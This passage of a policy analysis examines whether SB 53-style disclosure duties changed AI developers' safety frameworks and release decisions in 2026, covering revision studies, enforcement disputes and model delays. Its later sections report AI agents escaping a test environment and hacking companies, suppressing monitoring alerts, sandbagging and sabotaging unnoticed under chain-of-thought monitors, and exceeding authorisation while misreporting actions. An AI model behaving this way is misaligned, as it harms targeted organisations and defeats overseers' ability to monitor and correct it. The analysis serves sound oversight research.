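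The experiments with judges are the only randomised evidence among the five, and they support having the person who decides write the reasons before deciding. But the judges were in a classroom and had nothing at stake if they changed their minds. The Fed's committee is better evidence about powerful people who do have something at stake, though its transcripts record a debate and so could not be composed afterwards. The equivalent for an AI developer would be to publish the minutes of the launch discussion some years later. The delay would protect most commercial secrets, and publication would influence each of the people who drafted and approved the release, because they would know that their own words would be read. However, they might also move the real discussion outside the recorded meeting.

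Restaurant grades suggest that for publication to affect a business quickly, someone other than the owner must do the checking, customers must understand the result at a glance, and they must have another restaurant nearby. Bommasani and colleagues also recommend independent verification of safety claims, drawing on the history of consumer products and energy. Deciding what to grade is difficult for AI models. A restaurant inspector can look for rats, but testers have no settled list of what makes a model capable of contributing to a catastrophe. A developer that received an A on an incomplete list might stop looking for what the list missed.

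## What developers have published since 2025, and what followed when it was disputed

Developers often publish long explanations when they change their safety frameworks, but readers can rarely tell from them which commitments have changed. One study found that developers left out or only partly described 64% of the important changes. Outside challenges to what developers publish have had few visible consequences. In February 2026 OpenAI rejected a complaint that it had released a model in breach of its own framework, and no public enforcement action is known to have followed. California sued OpenAI in November over a cyberattack by the company's agents, but the state did not bring either of its two claims directly under SB 53. This evidence concerns AI developers directly, but it covers their frameworks and internal testing more than their reasons for releasing particular models.

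### Changes that readers can't see

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of frontier AI frameworks with what the developers had told the public about each revision. Twelve developers had published such frameworks, and seven had at least two labelled versions. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions.

In this study, a commitment is any statement in which a company binds itself to a practice, however loosely. Zhu counted a change as material, rather than mere rewording, if it altered what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who acts, how binding it is, what the company discloses, or what follows from a test result.

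Suppose a new version of Brockway's framework lets it release a model after testers have beaten the model's filter five times, up from two. If Brockway writes in the changelog that it has relaxed its limit on successful attacks, Zhu would call the change announced. If it writes "We updated our filter thresholds", the announcement is partial, because readers know where to look but not how the limit changed. If it mentions only "refined processes", the change is silent.

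The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the developer's own account does not identify. The strict version counts partial announcements as silent, and the lenient version does not:

strict rate = (silent + partly announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

Developers had published an account of eight of the twelve revisions. These eight contained 392 material changes, of which the developers fully announced 140, partly announced 134 and did not mention 118. The strict rate of unannounced changes, which includes those partly announced, is 64% (252 of 392), and the lenient rate, which excludes them, is 30% (118 of 392).

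xAI made the other four revisions but published no account of them, so Zhu could not calculate a rate. The 64% figure therefore excludes xAI.

| Revision | Later version published | Material changes | Weakened, as a share of changes to existing commitments | Silent (strict) | Silent (lenient) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | Before 2026 | 79 | 82% | 56% | 15% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | Before 2026 | 42 | 94% | 57% | 24% |
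| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | Before 2026 | 32 | 74% | 75% | 41% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 2026 | 86 | 93% | 67% | 31% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 2026 | 27 | 38% | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 2026 | 81 | 46% | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, first to second version | 2026 | 21 | 69% | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 2026 | 24 | 73% | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, four revisions | Three before 2026, one in 2026 | 88 | 65% | No account | No account |

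Of 306 changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. That figure excludes 173 new commitments. If all of those counted as strengthenings, the share would fall to slightly less than half of all material changes. Many frameworks have become both longer and less strict.

Developers plainly announced some of the changes that weakened their policies. Meta stated in its changelog that its response to a high-risk model had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Other changes are much harder to find. Google DeepMind used to define one danger threshold as AI substantially speeding up AI progress, for example to twice the 2020 to 2024 rate. The company removed the figure from the new version, which refers only to "historical rates", and said in its announcement that it had "sharpened" its definitions. OpenAI dropped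 a commitment to keep giving outside researchers and governments access for testing, and kept only a discretionary clause about outside evaluators. It did not mention this in any of the twelve items in its changelog.

On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings, and the share was higher for weakenings in seven of the eight revisions. Zhu thinks this fits decoupling better than structural secrecy, because information that merely gets lost should not favour the company, but does not claim that anyone meant to hide anything.

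On the lenient reading, however, the gap nearly disappears, with developers leaving out 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings altogether. With weakenings, they were more likely to mention the subject without saying which way the commitment had changed. That may be deliberate, or the people who write changelogs may be more interested in what they have added.

### Before and after SB 53

SB 53's duty to justify material changes to a framework took effect on 1 January 2026. In the three revisions published with an explanation before that date, developers left 60% of material changes unexplained, on the strict reading. In the five published after it, they left 67% unexplained. The share of weakenings left unexplained fell from 78% to 72%, in a comparison that includes xAI.

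Neither difference shows an effect of the law, because the comparison covers only a handful of revisions and the two groups include different companies. Meta, Microsoft and Naver appear only in the later group. Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both, but Anthropic's rate rose from 56% to 67% while Google DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%. SB 53 may not cover Naver, a South Korean company. Developers also knew before January that the law was coming, so the earlier revisions may already reflect it.

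The figures suggest that the duty to justify changes did not quickly make them visible. They don't measure whether companies thought harder about the changes. A company could also comply fully without lowering its rate, because SB 53 requires it to explain why its framework changed but not to list what changed.

### Who checked the coding

The study's main weakness is that no second human coded the data. Anthropic's model Claude did the first round of coding under rules Zhu wrote, and Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 rows individually and spot-checked the rest. Further runs of Claude models served as the reliability checks, and Zhu, whose hypothesis was being tested, settled the disagreements. Agreement among Claude models shows that the rules can be applied consistently, but the models may share the same mistakes, and Anthropic is one of the developers under study.

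The coders agreed well on whether a commitment had changed and in which direction, but much less on whether the developer had announced the change. On a sample checked by two other Claude models, agreement on the announcement question was about 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. That is below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions.

This matters most for the lenient rate. Zhu's re-examination of the disputed rows lowered it from 53% to 30%, mostly by reclassifying silent changes as partly announced. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, because it treats both classes alike. The finding that readers don't get a clear account of most changes is therefore fairly solid, but the share of changes that developers never mention is uncertain.

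The rates also depend on the unit of counting, because splitting one promise into three can turn one silent change into three. When Zhu counted whole sections of a framework instead of single commitments, and treated a section as announced if the developer had announced any change in it, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. Nobody has measured the same thing for other documents, such as bank rules or aviation manuals, so 64% could be unusually bad or ordinary.

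### Listing every change

Zhu proposes that the law require developers to list each material change to a commitment and state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, in a form that readers can check against the text. A redline, a marked-up copy showing every edit, would satisfy this duty. The European code already goes a little further than SB 53, since signatories must provide a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed and send the AI Office each update within five business days. But a general sentence can meet either SB 53's requirement or the code's.

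Across the eight revisions, the silent rate was somewhat lower when a developer listed more separate items, but it had little to do with the number of words the developer wrote. Microsoft listed six items for 21 material changes, 86% of which were silent, while OpenAI listed twelve items for 42 changes, 57% of which were silent. Eight revisions are too few to establish a pattern.

The clearest example is Anthropic's small revision from version 3.0 to 3.1, for which the company published a redline and two written summaries. Zhu found five material changes. The redline marked all five, but someone who read only the summaries would have missed two, one of them completely. The redline also marked trivial edits, and it did not show in which direction those two changes went.

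A list does not replace a justification, because Brockway could write "limit on successful attacks raised from two to five (weaker)" without explaining why. With both duties, it would have to give a reason for each weakening, which would be harder to write than one paragraph about the whole revision. The list might also affect the decision itself, though no one has tested this. An executive who approves a new framework based on a summary may not know that the limit has changed, but would see it on a list.

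Companies would still argue about which changes are material, and some changes are hard to classify. In Zhu's data, 54 changes strengthened a commitment in one respect and weakened it in another. A duty tied to new version numbers would also not cover files that developers quietly replace. Zhu found nine cases in which a developer had posted changed text at the same address or under the same version label, and two of these involved material changes.

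Brockway could publish a similar list with each release, stating which tests it had dropped since its previous model, which limits it had raised and where it had departed from its framework. Readers could then question specific changes, even if the company's general argument for the release was vague.

### Did the law make Anthropic promise less?

Critics of laws like SB 53 can argue that companies will promise less if the state holds them to their promises. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 seems to be an example. It took effect in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 came into force, and 93% of its material changes to existing commitments weakened them.

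Under the old policy, Anthropic promised to pause training a sufficiently capable model until it had the required security in place. In Version 3.0, it makes a narrower promise to delay development and deployment as needed if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one too. The promise ends when the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. Version 3.0 also removes a commitment to delete a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, in some situations where security fell short.

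Anthropic said publicly that it made the change because it wanted "more realistic unilateral commitments" that it could still achieve in the current environment. It separately set out what it thinks the whole industry should do. The concern is competition, since a company that pauses alone loses ground to rivals that don't, and the public may be no safer. Anthropic didn't cite legal liability as a reason, though a company has little incentive to disclose that motive.

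The timing supports the legal explanation less than it first seems to. In October 2024, Anthropic had already weakened its promise to pause when version 2.0 replaced it in some cases with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk". About 82% of that version's changes to existing commitments weakened them. The share was 94% in OpenAI's revision of April 2025, which also came before California passed SB 53. If legal force were the main cause, weakening changes should have become more common after January 2026. Across all the companies they became slightly less common, and most of Google DeepMind's changes in 2026 strengthened commitments.

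SB 53 also may not bind Anthropic to its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which repeats the law's language on revisions almost verbatim. If that is the framework that counts under SB 53, Anthropic could have kept the pause commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy with less legal risk.

One change does support the critics. The old policy described security audits in detail, including independent validation of the risk assessment, checks on samples of the security controls, and tests by expert attackers with a record in competitions. Version 3.0 dropped these commitments, and the compliance framework says only that Anthropic regularly tests its security controls and has them independently reviewed. The detailed promises were in a voluntary document, and a lawyer would probably advise vaguer ones in a document written for the law. But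 this is one passage, and outsiders can't check whether other promises in the compliance framework became vaguer over time, because Anthropic has withdrawn its three earlier versions.

Version 3.0 shows more clearly that a long justification can leave readers uninformed. Anthropic's account of the revision was more than 14,000 words, by far the longest in the study, and in it the company argued openly for the most controversial change. But 58 of the 86 material changes counted as silent on the strict reading, and 27 on the lenient one. Those 27 included the removal of a promise to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic has not published a redline for this revision, its largest, though it has for five of the seven later ones.

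Anthropic promised less in some respects, but version 3.0 also added 26 commitments, and the company now gives its reasons mainly in its regular Risk Reports. It has moved from promising to stop under fixed conditions towards promising to explain why it continues. Whether that makes its decisions more careful depends on how seriously its executives take those explanations. The promise to stop may have been worth little if Anthropic would drop it as soon as a rival caught up, but everyone could see when the company broke it.

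### What is known about system cards

Frameworks are easier to study than system cards because successive versions cover the same topics. Zhu deliberately left out system cards. No known study has examined whether system cards state why the developer released the model.

Related research measures disclosure in general. Zhu notes that an analysis of 32,111 model cards, which are simpler documents that accompany AI models, found that developers filled them in very unevenly. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates large developers on how much they disclose, improved early on but then fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. The 2025 edition used new questions and covered additional companies, so part of the fall may come from a harder test. A developer could also score well on the index by publishing facts without giving any reasons.

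Before SB 53, several developers launched important models without a system card:

- Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later.
- OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card, on the ground that it was not a frontier model.
- xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and published a model card in August.

SB 53 would now forbid such delays for any model it covers, because the transparency report is due by deployment. It would also change OpenAI's argument about GPT-4.1, because whether a model counts as a frontier model now depends on the computing power used to train it, not on the developer's opinion. But outsiders often don't know that figure, so they may be unable to tell whether a missing report breaks the law.

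These are only prominent examples, and no known count covers launches after 1 January 2026, so it is impossible to say how far the law has reduced late or missing cards. If it has, the reports may be more punctual without being more informative. The first known dispute under the law concerned a model that had a system card at launch.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. Within days, The Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks changes to AI companies' policies, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. OpenAI disputed the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

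The disagreement was about what OpenAI's own framework required. The Midas Project argued that a model with High cyber capability needed safeguards against its own misbehavior, such as deceiving its operators, and that OpenAI had launched GPT-5.3-Codex without them. OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work on its own for long periods, which it did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex could do. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had complied with the law.

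Because OpenAI had published both the framework and the system card, The Midas Project could compare them and identify a possible contradiction within days, without access to OpenAI's records. A duty to publish needs competent outside readers like The Midas Project.

No public enforcement action over this release is known, and no court has decided which reading is right. California's attorney general may have looked into the complaint privately, agreed with OpenAI, or prioritized other matters.

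The dispute exposes a weakness in making companies follow rules they write themselves. If an ambiguous commitment means whatever the company later says it meant, the company can avoid ever breaking it by writing it vaguely. Brockway could promise "appropriate safeguards for high-risk models" and decide after each launch what was appropriate. Courts often read an unclear contract term against the party that wrote it. A similar rule for frameworks would give companies a reason to be precise, though it might also lead them to remove the commitment.

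It would have been better to settle the question before the launch. If OpenAI had noticed the ambiguity then, it could have changed the framework and published a justification under SB 53, and critics could have debated whether the safeguards should depend on the model's autonomy. Because the dispute came after the launch, they had to debate whether OpenAI had kept its word, and the company had a product to defend.

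### California's suit against OpenAI

California did sue OpenAI later in the year, but over a different event. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a testing environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face for about two and a half days. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the suit in San Francisco on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment and missed signs that agents had already escaped.

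International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two claims in the case. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second is for public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The complaint's title page cites only the statutes for these two claims, and its introduction doesn't mention SB 53.

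SB 53 could still enter the case indirectly. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful practices, so the state could argue that OpenAI violated it by breaking SB 53. Whether the state makes this argument is unconfirmed. In the introduction, the state accuses OpenAI of failing "to comply with its own internal policies", which resembles a breach of SB 53's duty to follow a published framework, but the internal policies and the published framework may not be the same documents.

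The older laws probably suit this case better than SB 53. SB 53 bans false statements about catastrophic risk and compliance with the framework, so the state might have to argue whether an attack on one company's servers had anything to do with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An ordinary deception claim does not require that argument. The older laws also let the state ask for more than a fine. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct he calls risky. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* reports that the suit would also force the company to adopt monitoring systems and secure testing environments.

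OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the state's suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI laboratory had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. As of 17 November, no court had ruled on any of the allegations.

Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", as quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK points out that these are cases the company reported, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks.

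California's suit concerns how OpenAI tested its models and what it told the public about that testing, not a decision to release a model. It matters for public justification because the state is using the company's published statements against it. OpenAI had assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, and California says those assurances were misleading. If the state wins, an executive who approves a public explanation will know that a court may later compare it with the company's internal records.

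The same threat could make companies less candid. According to the Associated Press, Bonta's complaint also cites OpenAI's own published reports that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other developers may keep such findings private.

A developer that had published nothing about its safeguards could still face the nuisance claim after the same attack, because that claim is about the testing itself. If companies were liable only for what they say, they would have more reason to say nothing. Liability for conduct reduces that incentive, so a law that punishes false explanations works better alongside one that punishes the dangerous conduct.

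The investigation also shows how much harder it is to obtain information after an incident. California Attorney General Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. If the state is right, even an official with legal powers struggled to get much beyond what the company had chosen to publish. A law requiring developers to hand over their unredacted reasons at launch would avoid part of this struggle.

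OpenAI has also changed its position on regulation. In August, a month after the attack, it asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had earlier opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI may have concluded that stricter rules are needed. It may also prefer a detailed statute, which would bind its rivals too, to lawsuits under broad older laws, in which a judge decides afterwards what the company should have done.

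### What a violation costs

SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of such a company's yearly revenue, and far less for the largest developers. The Los Angeles Times cites a report that AI-related venture capital in California reached $366 billion in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic.

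The comparison with revenue makes the penalty look trivial, but revenue is the wrong measure of the incentive. A company deciding whether to break the rule compares the expected penalty with what it gains from breaking it. Suppose Brockway has revenue of $500 million, and its framework requires ten more days of testing before launch. The new model would raise revenue by 5%, and half of the increase would be profit. Launching ten days early would then bring in

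$500 million × 10/365 × 0.05 × 0.5 ≈ $340,000.

If Brockway were certain to be fined $1 million, launching early would not be worth it. If it thinks it has only a one-in-ten chance of paying, the expected fine is $100,000, and launching early is worth it. The fine deters Brockway only if the chance of paying is above about 34%.

For a company forty times as large, with the same percentages, the early launch would be worth about $13.7 million. Even a guaranteed fine of $1 million would not deter the company. The same maximum fine can therefore be a threat to a company just above the threshold but a minor expense for a market leader.

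The gain also depends on the kind of violation. Adding a missing summary to a transparency report may take a few days of staff time, so even a modest risk of a fine could persuade a company to write it. But if the summary would reveal a failed safety test just before a large sale, the company might give up far more than $1 million to keep it quiet.

It is also unclear how a court would count violations. If Brockway published the same misleading sentence about its filter in a framework, a system card and a blog post, a court might count one violation or three. The Californian suit raises the same problem with much smaller sums. The state seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant, and it has named two OpenAI entities. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both, the penalties would total only $400,000. If it counted every misled customer, the total could be enormous.

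The fine may also be the least serious consequence for a developer. A court order restricting OpenAI's testing could slow its next model, and giving up profits could cost more than any civil penalty. An accusation alone can occupy senior staff for months, worry business customers and give employees a reason to leave. Comparing $1 million with a company's revenue leaves out these effects. They are also hard to predict, and a chief executive under pressure to launch may give little weight to a consequence that no company has yet suffered for a badly justified release.

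## Whether release decisions have changed

AI developers restricted, delayed or shelved several important models in 2026, the first year of SB 53. They publicly explained each decision, but no American AI law required them to give those reasons. No developer is known to have said that a publication requirement changed its decision. Test results, security incidents that summer, and pressure from governments, customers and investors could explain every case. Almost all the evidence comes from the developers' own accounts.

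### Claude Mythos Preview

In April Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The company announced that it would not make the model generally available, citing the model's "large increase in capabilities", and would instead let a limited set of partners use it to strengthen their defences. The 244-page card was Anthropic's first for a model it was not offering commercially, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

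SB 53 probably required the risk assessment summaries in the card, because giving partners even limited access counts as deployment. It did not require Anthropic to explain why it delayed access for everyone else.

Amodei said more in October, after the critic Nathan Calvin accused Anthropic of caring mainly about winning the race to build superintelligence. As Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reported, Amodei replied that the company had held Mythos back for four months. The Chinese news report 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026) gives his timeline. Anthropic had trained a model of this class by February, but its safeguards against cyber misuse weren't ready until June. It then released Claude Fable 5 to the public with extra precautions and gave Claude Mythos 5 only to selected partners, according to *Behold Mythos!*

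Amodei thought the wait had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post. The public learned this six months after the system card came out, and only because someone had attacked the company.

The summer's incidents can't explain Anthropic's decision, because it restricted the model about three months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. SB 53 was already in force, so the timing is consistent with an effect of the law. But the test results are enough to explain the restriction, since a model that can break into well-protected software is risky to sell to everyone, whether or not the developer has to justify the release publicly. Anthropic may also have lacked the computing power to serve a large new model to all its customers, but outsiders would need its capacity figures from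 that spring to check.

### GPT-6 Astra, delayed and then released

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a level none of its earlier models had reached. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), saying that transparency with the public and safety and security specialists was important. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) presented this as a slower release, although OpenAI's post mentioned only internal pauses. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release. It didn't give the original launch date, so outsiders can't tell how long the delay was.

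OpenAI stopped one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026). It attributed the pause to the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence about Astra's abilities. The company reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. If these figures are right, OpenAI changed its practices and not only its documentation.

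The attack alone could explain much of this. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI learned of it a week after it happened, then added more monitoring of its agents and isolated its testing environments more strictly. The company would have had good reason to make these changes even if it did not have to publish anything.

By 1 September, OpenAI had judged Astra's safeguards sufficient under its Preparedness Framework, without mentioning any law. In a set of attempts to get around its cyber restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test modelled on the Hugging Face attack, in which a model could target off-limits systems instead of solving its task. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. OpenAI still limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers at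 first.

On 3 September, the day of the release, OpenAI disclosed a less favourable result in its *Safety overview* (2026). Models like Astra write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, which OpenAI's monitors check for signs of misconduct. Astra was harder to monitor this way than its predecessor. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught and sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed.

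OpenAI released Astra anyway and gave reasons that readers can dispute. It argued that these findings came largely from tests in which people instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. That comparison is less reassuring if the flags came from monitors like those in the tests, because a model better at evading them would also receive fewer flags.

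Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that, in simulations, the UK government's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers. OpenAI, by contrast, had found that Astra was better at staying within its authorised scope. Both findings may be correct because the tests differed, but customers would have to know which test better resembles their own use of the model.

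OpenAI's explanation for accepting the weaker monitoring went beyond the summaries that SB 53 requires. The company probably gave this explanation more because of the promise in its Preparedness Framework than because of the law.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and Meta's Muse

On 28 September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). OpenAI had made the model more persistent with difficult tasks, but in tests it sometimes carried on without asking permission. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but does not name them.

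OpenAI did not have to publish a transparency report for a model it withheld. The public learned the company's reasons from a statement and a newspaper interview, in much less detail than for Astra. Any disclosure duty that applies only to releases leaves this gap. OpenAI had accepted weaker monitoring in one model and then rejected another for exceeding its authority. Explaining both decisions together would show which risks the company will accept.

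The test results are the simplest explanation for the delay, but the timing may also have mattered. OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. OpenAI was also opening its conference for software developers. Launching a model known to exceed its instructions would have been hard to defend to either audience.

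Much less is known about Meta's decision. On 15 September its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company had "delayed shipping Muse for several months to focus on safety and security". Infobae's *Zuckerberg cree que cada empresa tiene "la responsabilidad para avanzar* (2026) describes Muse as a personal AI agent. Zuckerberg gave no dates and named no tests or safeguards. He was writing a few days after Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, and he wanted to show that companies could act without waiting for their rivals.

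His post, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026), is still useful because he described two incentives unrelated to publishing reasons for release decisions. He argued that customers won't want agents that disobey them and that developers face significant liability if their models cause harm. An ordinary product delay would also fit what he wrote.

### Anthropic's pause at the end of the year

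On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic was holding back new models again. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the pause covers only some of these models and will last until Anthropic is better at detecting and preventing misuse. The company also moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei said no safety or security incident had prompted this.

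Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the training begin. Anthropic had also launched Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading, so the delay did not hold up those products.

The law did require Anthropic to tell prospective investors about risks like this. The prospectus it filed on 26 October, before selling shares to the public, listed among its business risks that it had recently delayed training a new model "for more than a month" to better protect the model against theft. Tech Trenches believes the delay was real because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That legal risk makes the disclosure more credible than a blog post, but Anthropic wrote it after deciding on the delay, so it can't show that the prospect of disclosure influenced the timing.

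The table summarises the five cases. The last column is an inference, and in each case the developer's own explanation may be true and complete.

| Decision | Public reasons first given | Public reasons required by AI law? | Developer's explanation | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview for partners only | April, with the system card | No, but probably summaries of risk assessments | Jump in capabilities, safeguards not ready | Limited computing power |
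| GPT-6 Astra delayed, then released with limited cyber access | In stages from 7 August to 3 September | No, but summaries by launch | Critical cyber capabilities and the Hugging Face attack | Government attention |
| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | 28 September | No, and no summaries either | Exceeded its authority and misreported its actions | White House meeting, worried customers |
| Muse delayed | 15 September, apparently after the delay | No | Safety and security | Liability, customers, ordinary lateness |
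| Anthropic's pause in general releases | 30 November | No | Misuse detection not yet good enough | Limited computing power, support for the laws Amodei wants |

### What staff have said

No current or former employee of a frontier developer is known to have said publicly that having to publish changed a test, a safeguard or a launch date. Jain attributed the GPT-6.1 decision to test results. OpenAI said it announced the August findings about Astra to be transparent, but did not suggest that expecting to make an announcement had affected its testing.

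By one account, senior members of Anthropic's safety team sent chief executive Amodei an internal message in February 2025, before SB 53, warning that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could help people create biological weapons if it lacked the right safeguards. Bloomberg Businessweek reports that the release was only days away and that competitors were hurrying their own models to market. Staff gave this warning without any legal duty to publish, so similar warnings in 2026 would not by themselves show that SB 53 had an effect.

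In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. Almost without fail, he writes, those companies then became much more interested in the practice. If he is right, published safety practices influence rivals through hiring. But he is describing voluntary practices at a company that benefits from the story. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) adds that candidates may name a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about its importance. He also thinks that circumstances sometimes force Anthropic to do the right thing, in ways that outsiders can't easily see.

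The lack of testimony is only weak evidence against an effect. Employees may have signed confidentiality agreements, and the people who draft a system card may not know what changed the chief executive's mind. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who could ask staff which tests they added after learning that the results would be public, and then look for those tests in the dated drafts of the system card. Asking whether transparency mattered would reveal little, because almost everyone would say yes.

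### Why the cases can't isolate the effect of a duty

Even if nothing else had changed in 2026, these cases could show only the effect of SB 53's duty to publish a framework and test summaries, not what a duty to justify releases would do.

Much else changed too. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the incidents that companies disclosed between July and September. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic's Claude broke into three organisations during tests, Meta's Muse hacked another company, and Google's Gemini broke into three. Google disclosed its incidents four months after they happened, following an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal. In the same months, California was investigating OpenAI, and other developers could see that they might be next.

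The federal government was also becoming more involved. By June, President Trump had issued an executive order on AI, and Amodei wanted him to go further and make safety testing mandatory (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). The models were improving too, and Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that progress had accelerated sharply since about the summer. More dangerous models should lead to more delays even without a disclosure law.

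The five prominent cases also don't show how often companies held models back, because companies like to announce delays that make them look careful, while a developer that shortened its testing to meet a launch date has no reason to mention it. A fair count would include every release that went ahead, such as Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic launched ten days after Amodei's September essay.

Cause and effect may even run the other way, with careful decisions leading to detailed explanations. A company that has examined a release carefully can give a good account of its decision and may publish one for that reason. Careful decisions and detailed explanations would then appear together even if the duty to explain had no effect on the decisions.

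### Comparisons that might isolate it

A better study would look beyond the number of delays, which can reflect nervousness rather than care. Researchers could record whether a developer changed a test, a safeguard, the group of users or the launch date between its first internal risk review and the release. Specialists who don't know whether the law applied could then judge whether each change made sense. Both steps require internal records, which a regulator or embedded evaluators would have to provide. The comparisons below are proposals, and no known study has carried them out.

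Lawfare notes that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue, so researchers could compare developers slightly above it with developers slightly below it. They would measure the share of frontier releases that developers changed after the first review. Company size is the main confounder, since a growing company also hires lawyers and safety staff and gains customers who ask difficult questions. Startups also dispute that the exemption spares them the cost of compliance. If they are right, smaller companies already behave partly as if the law covered them, and the comparison would understate the law's effect. The comparison is also limited because few companies near the threshold are likely to train frontier models.

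Comparing the same developer's releases before and after January 2026 holds the company constant. Researchers could match upgrades of similar size and measure how often the developer changed something after the first review, and how much time passed between that review and the launch. The main confounder is that the models also became more capable. Stopping the comparison in early July 2026 would exclude the Hugging Face attack and what followed, but it would leave only about six months of releases in the later period. Developers may also have changed their habits before the law took effect.

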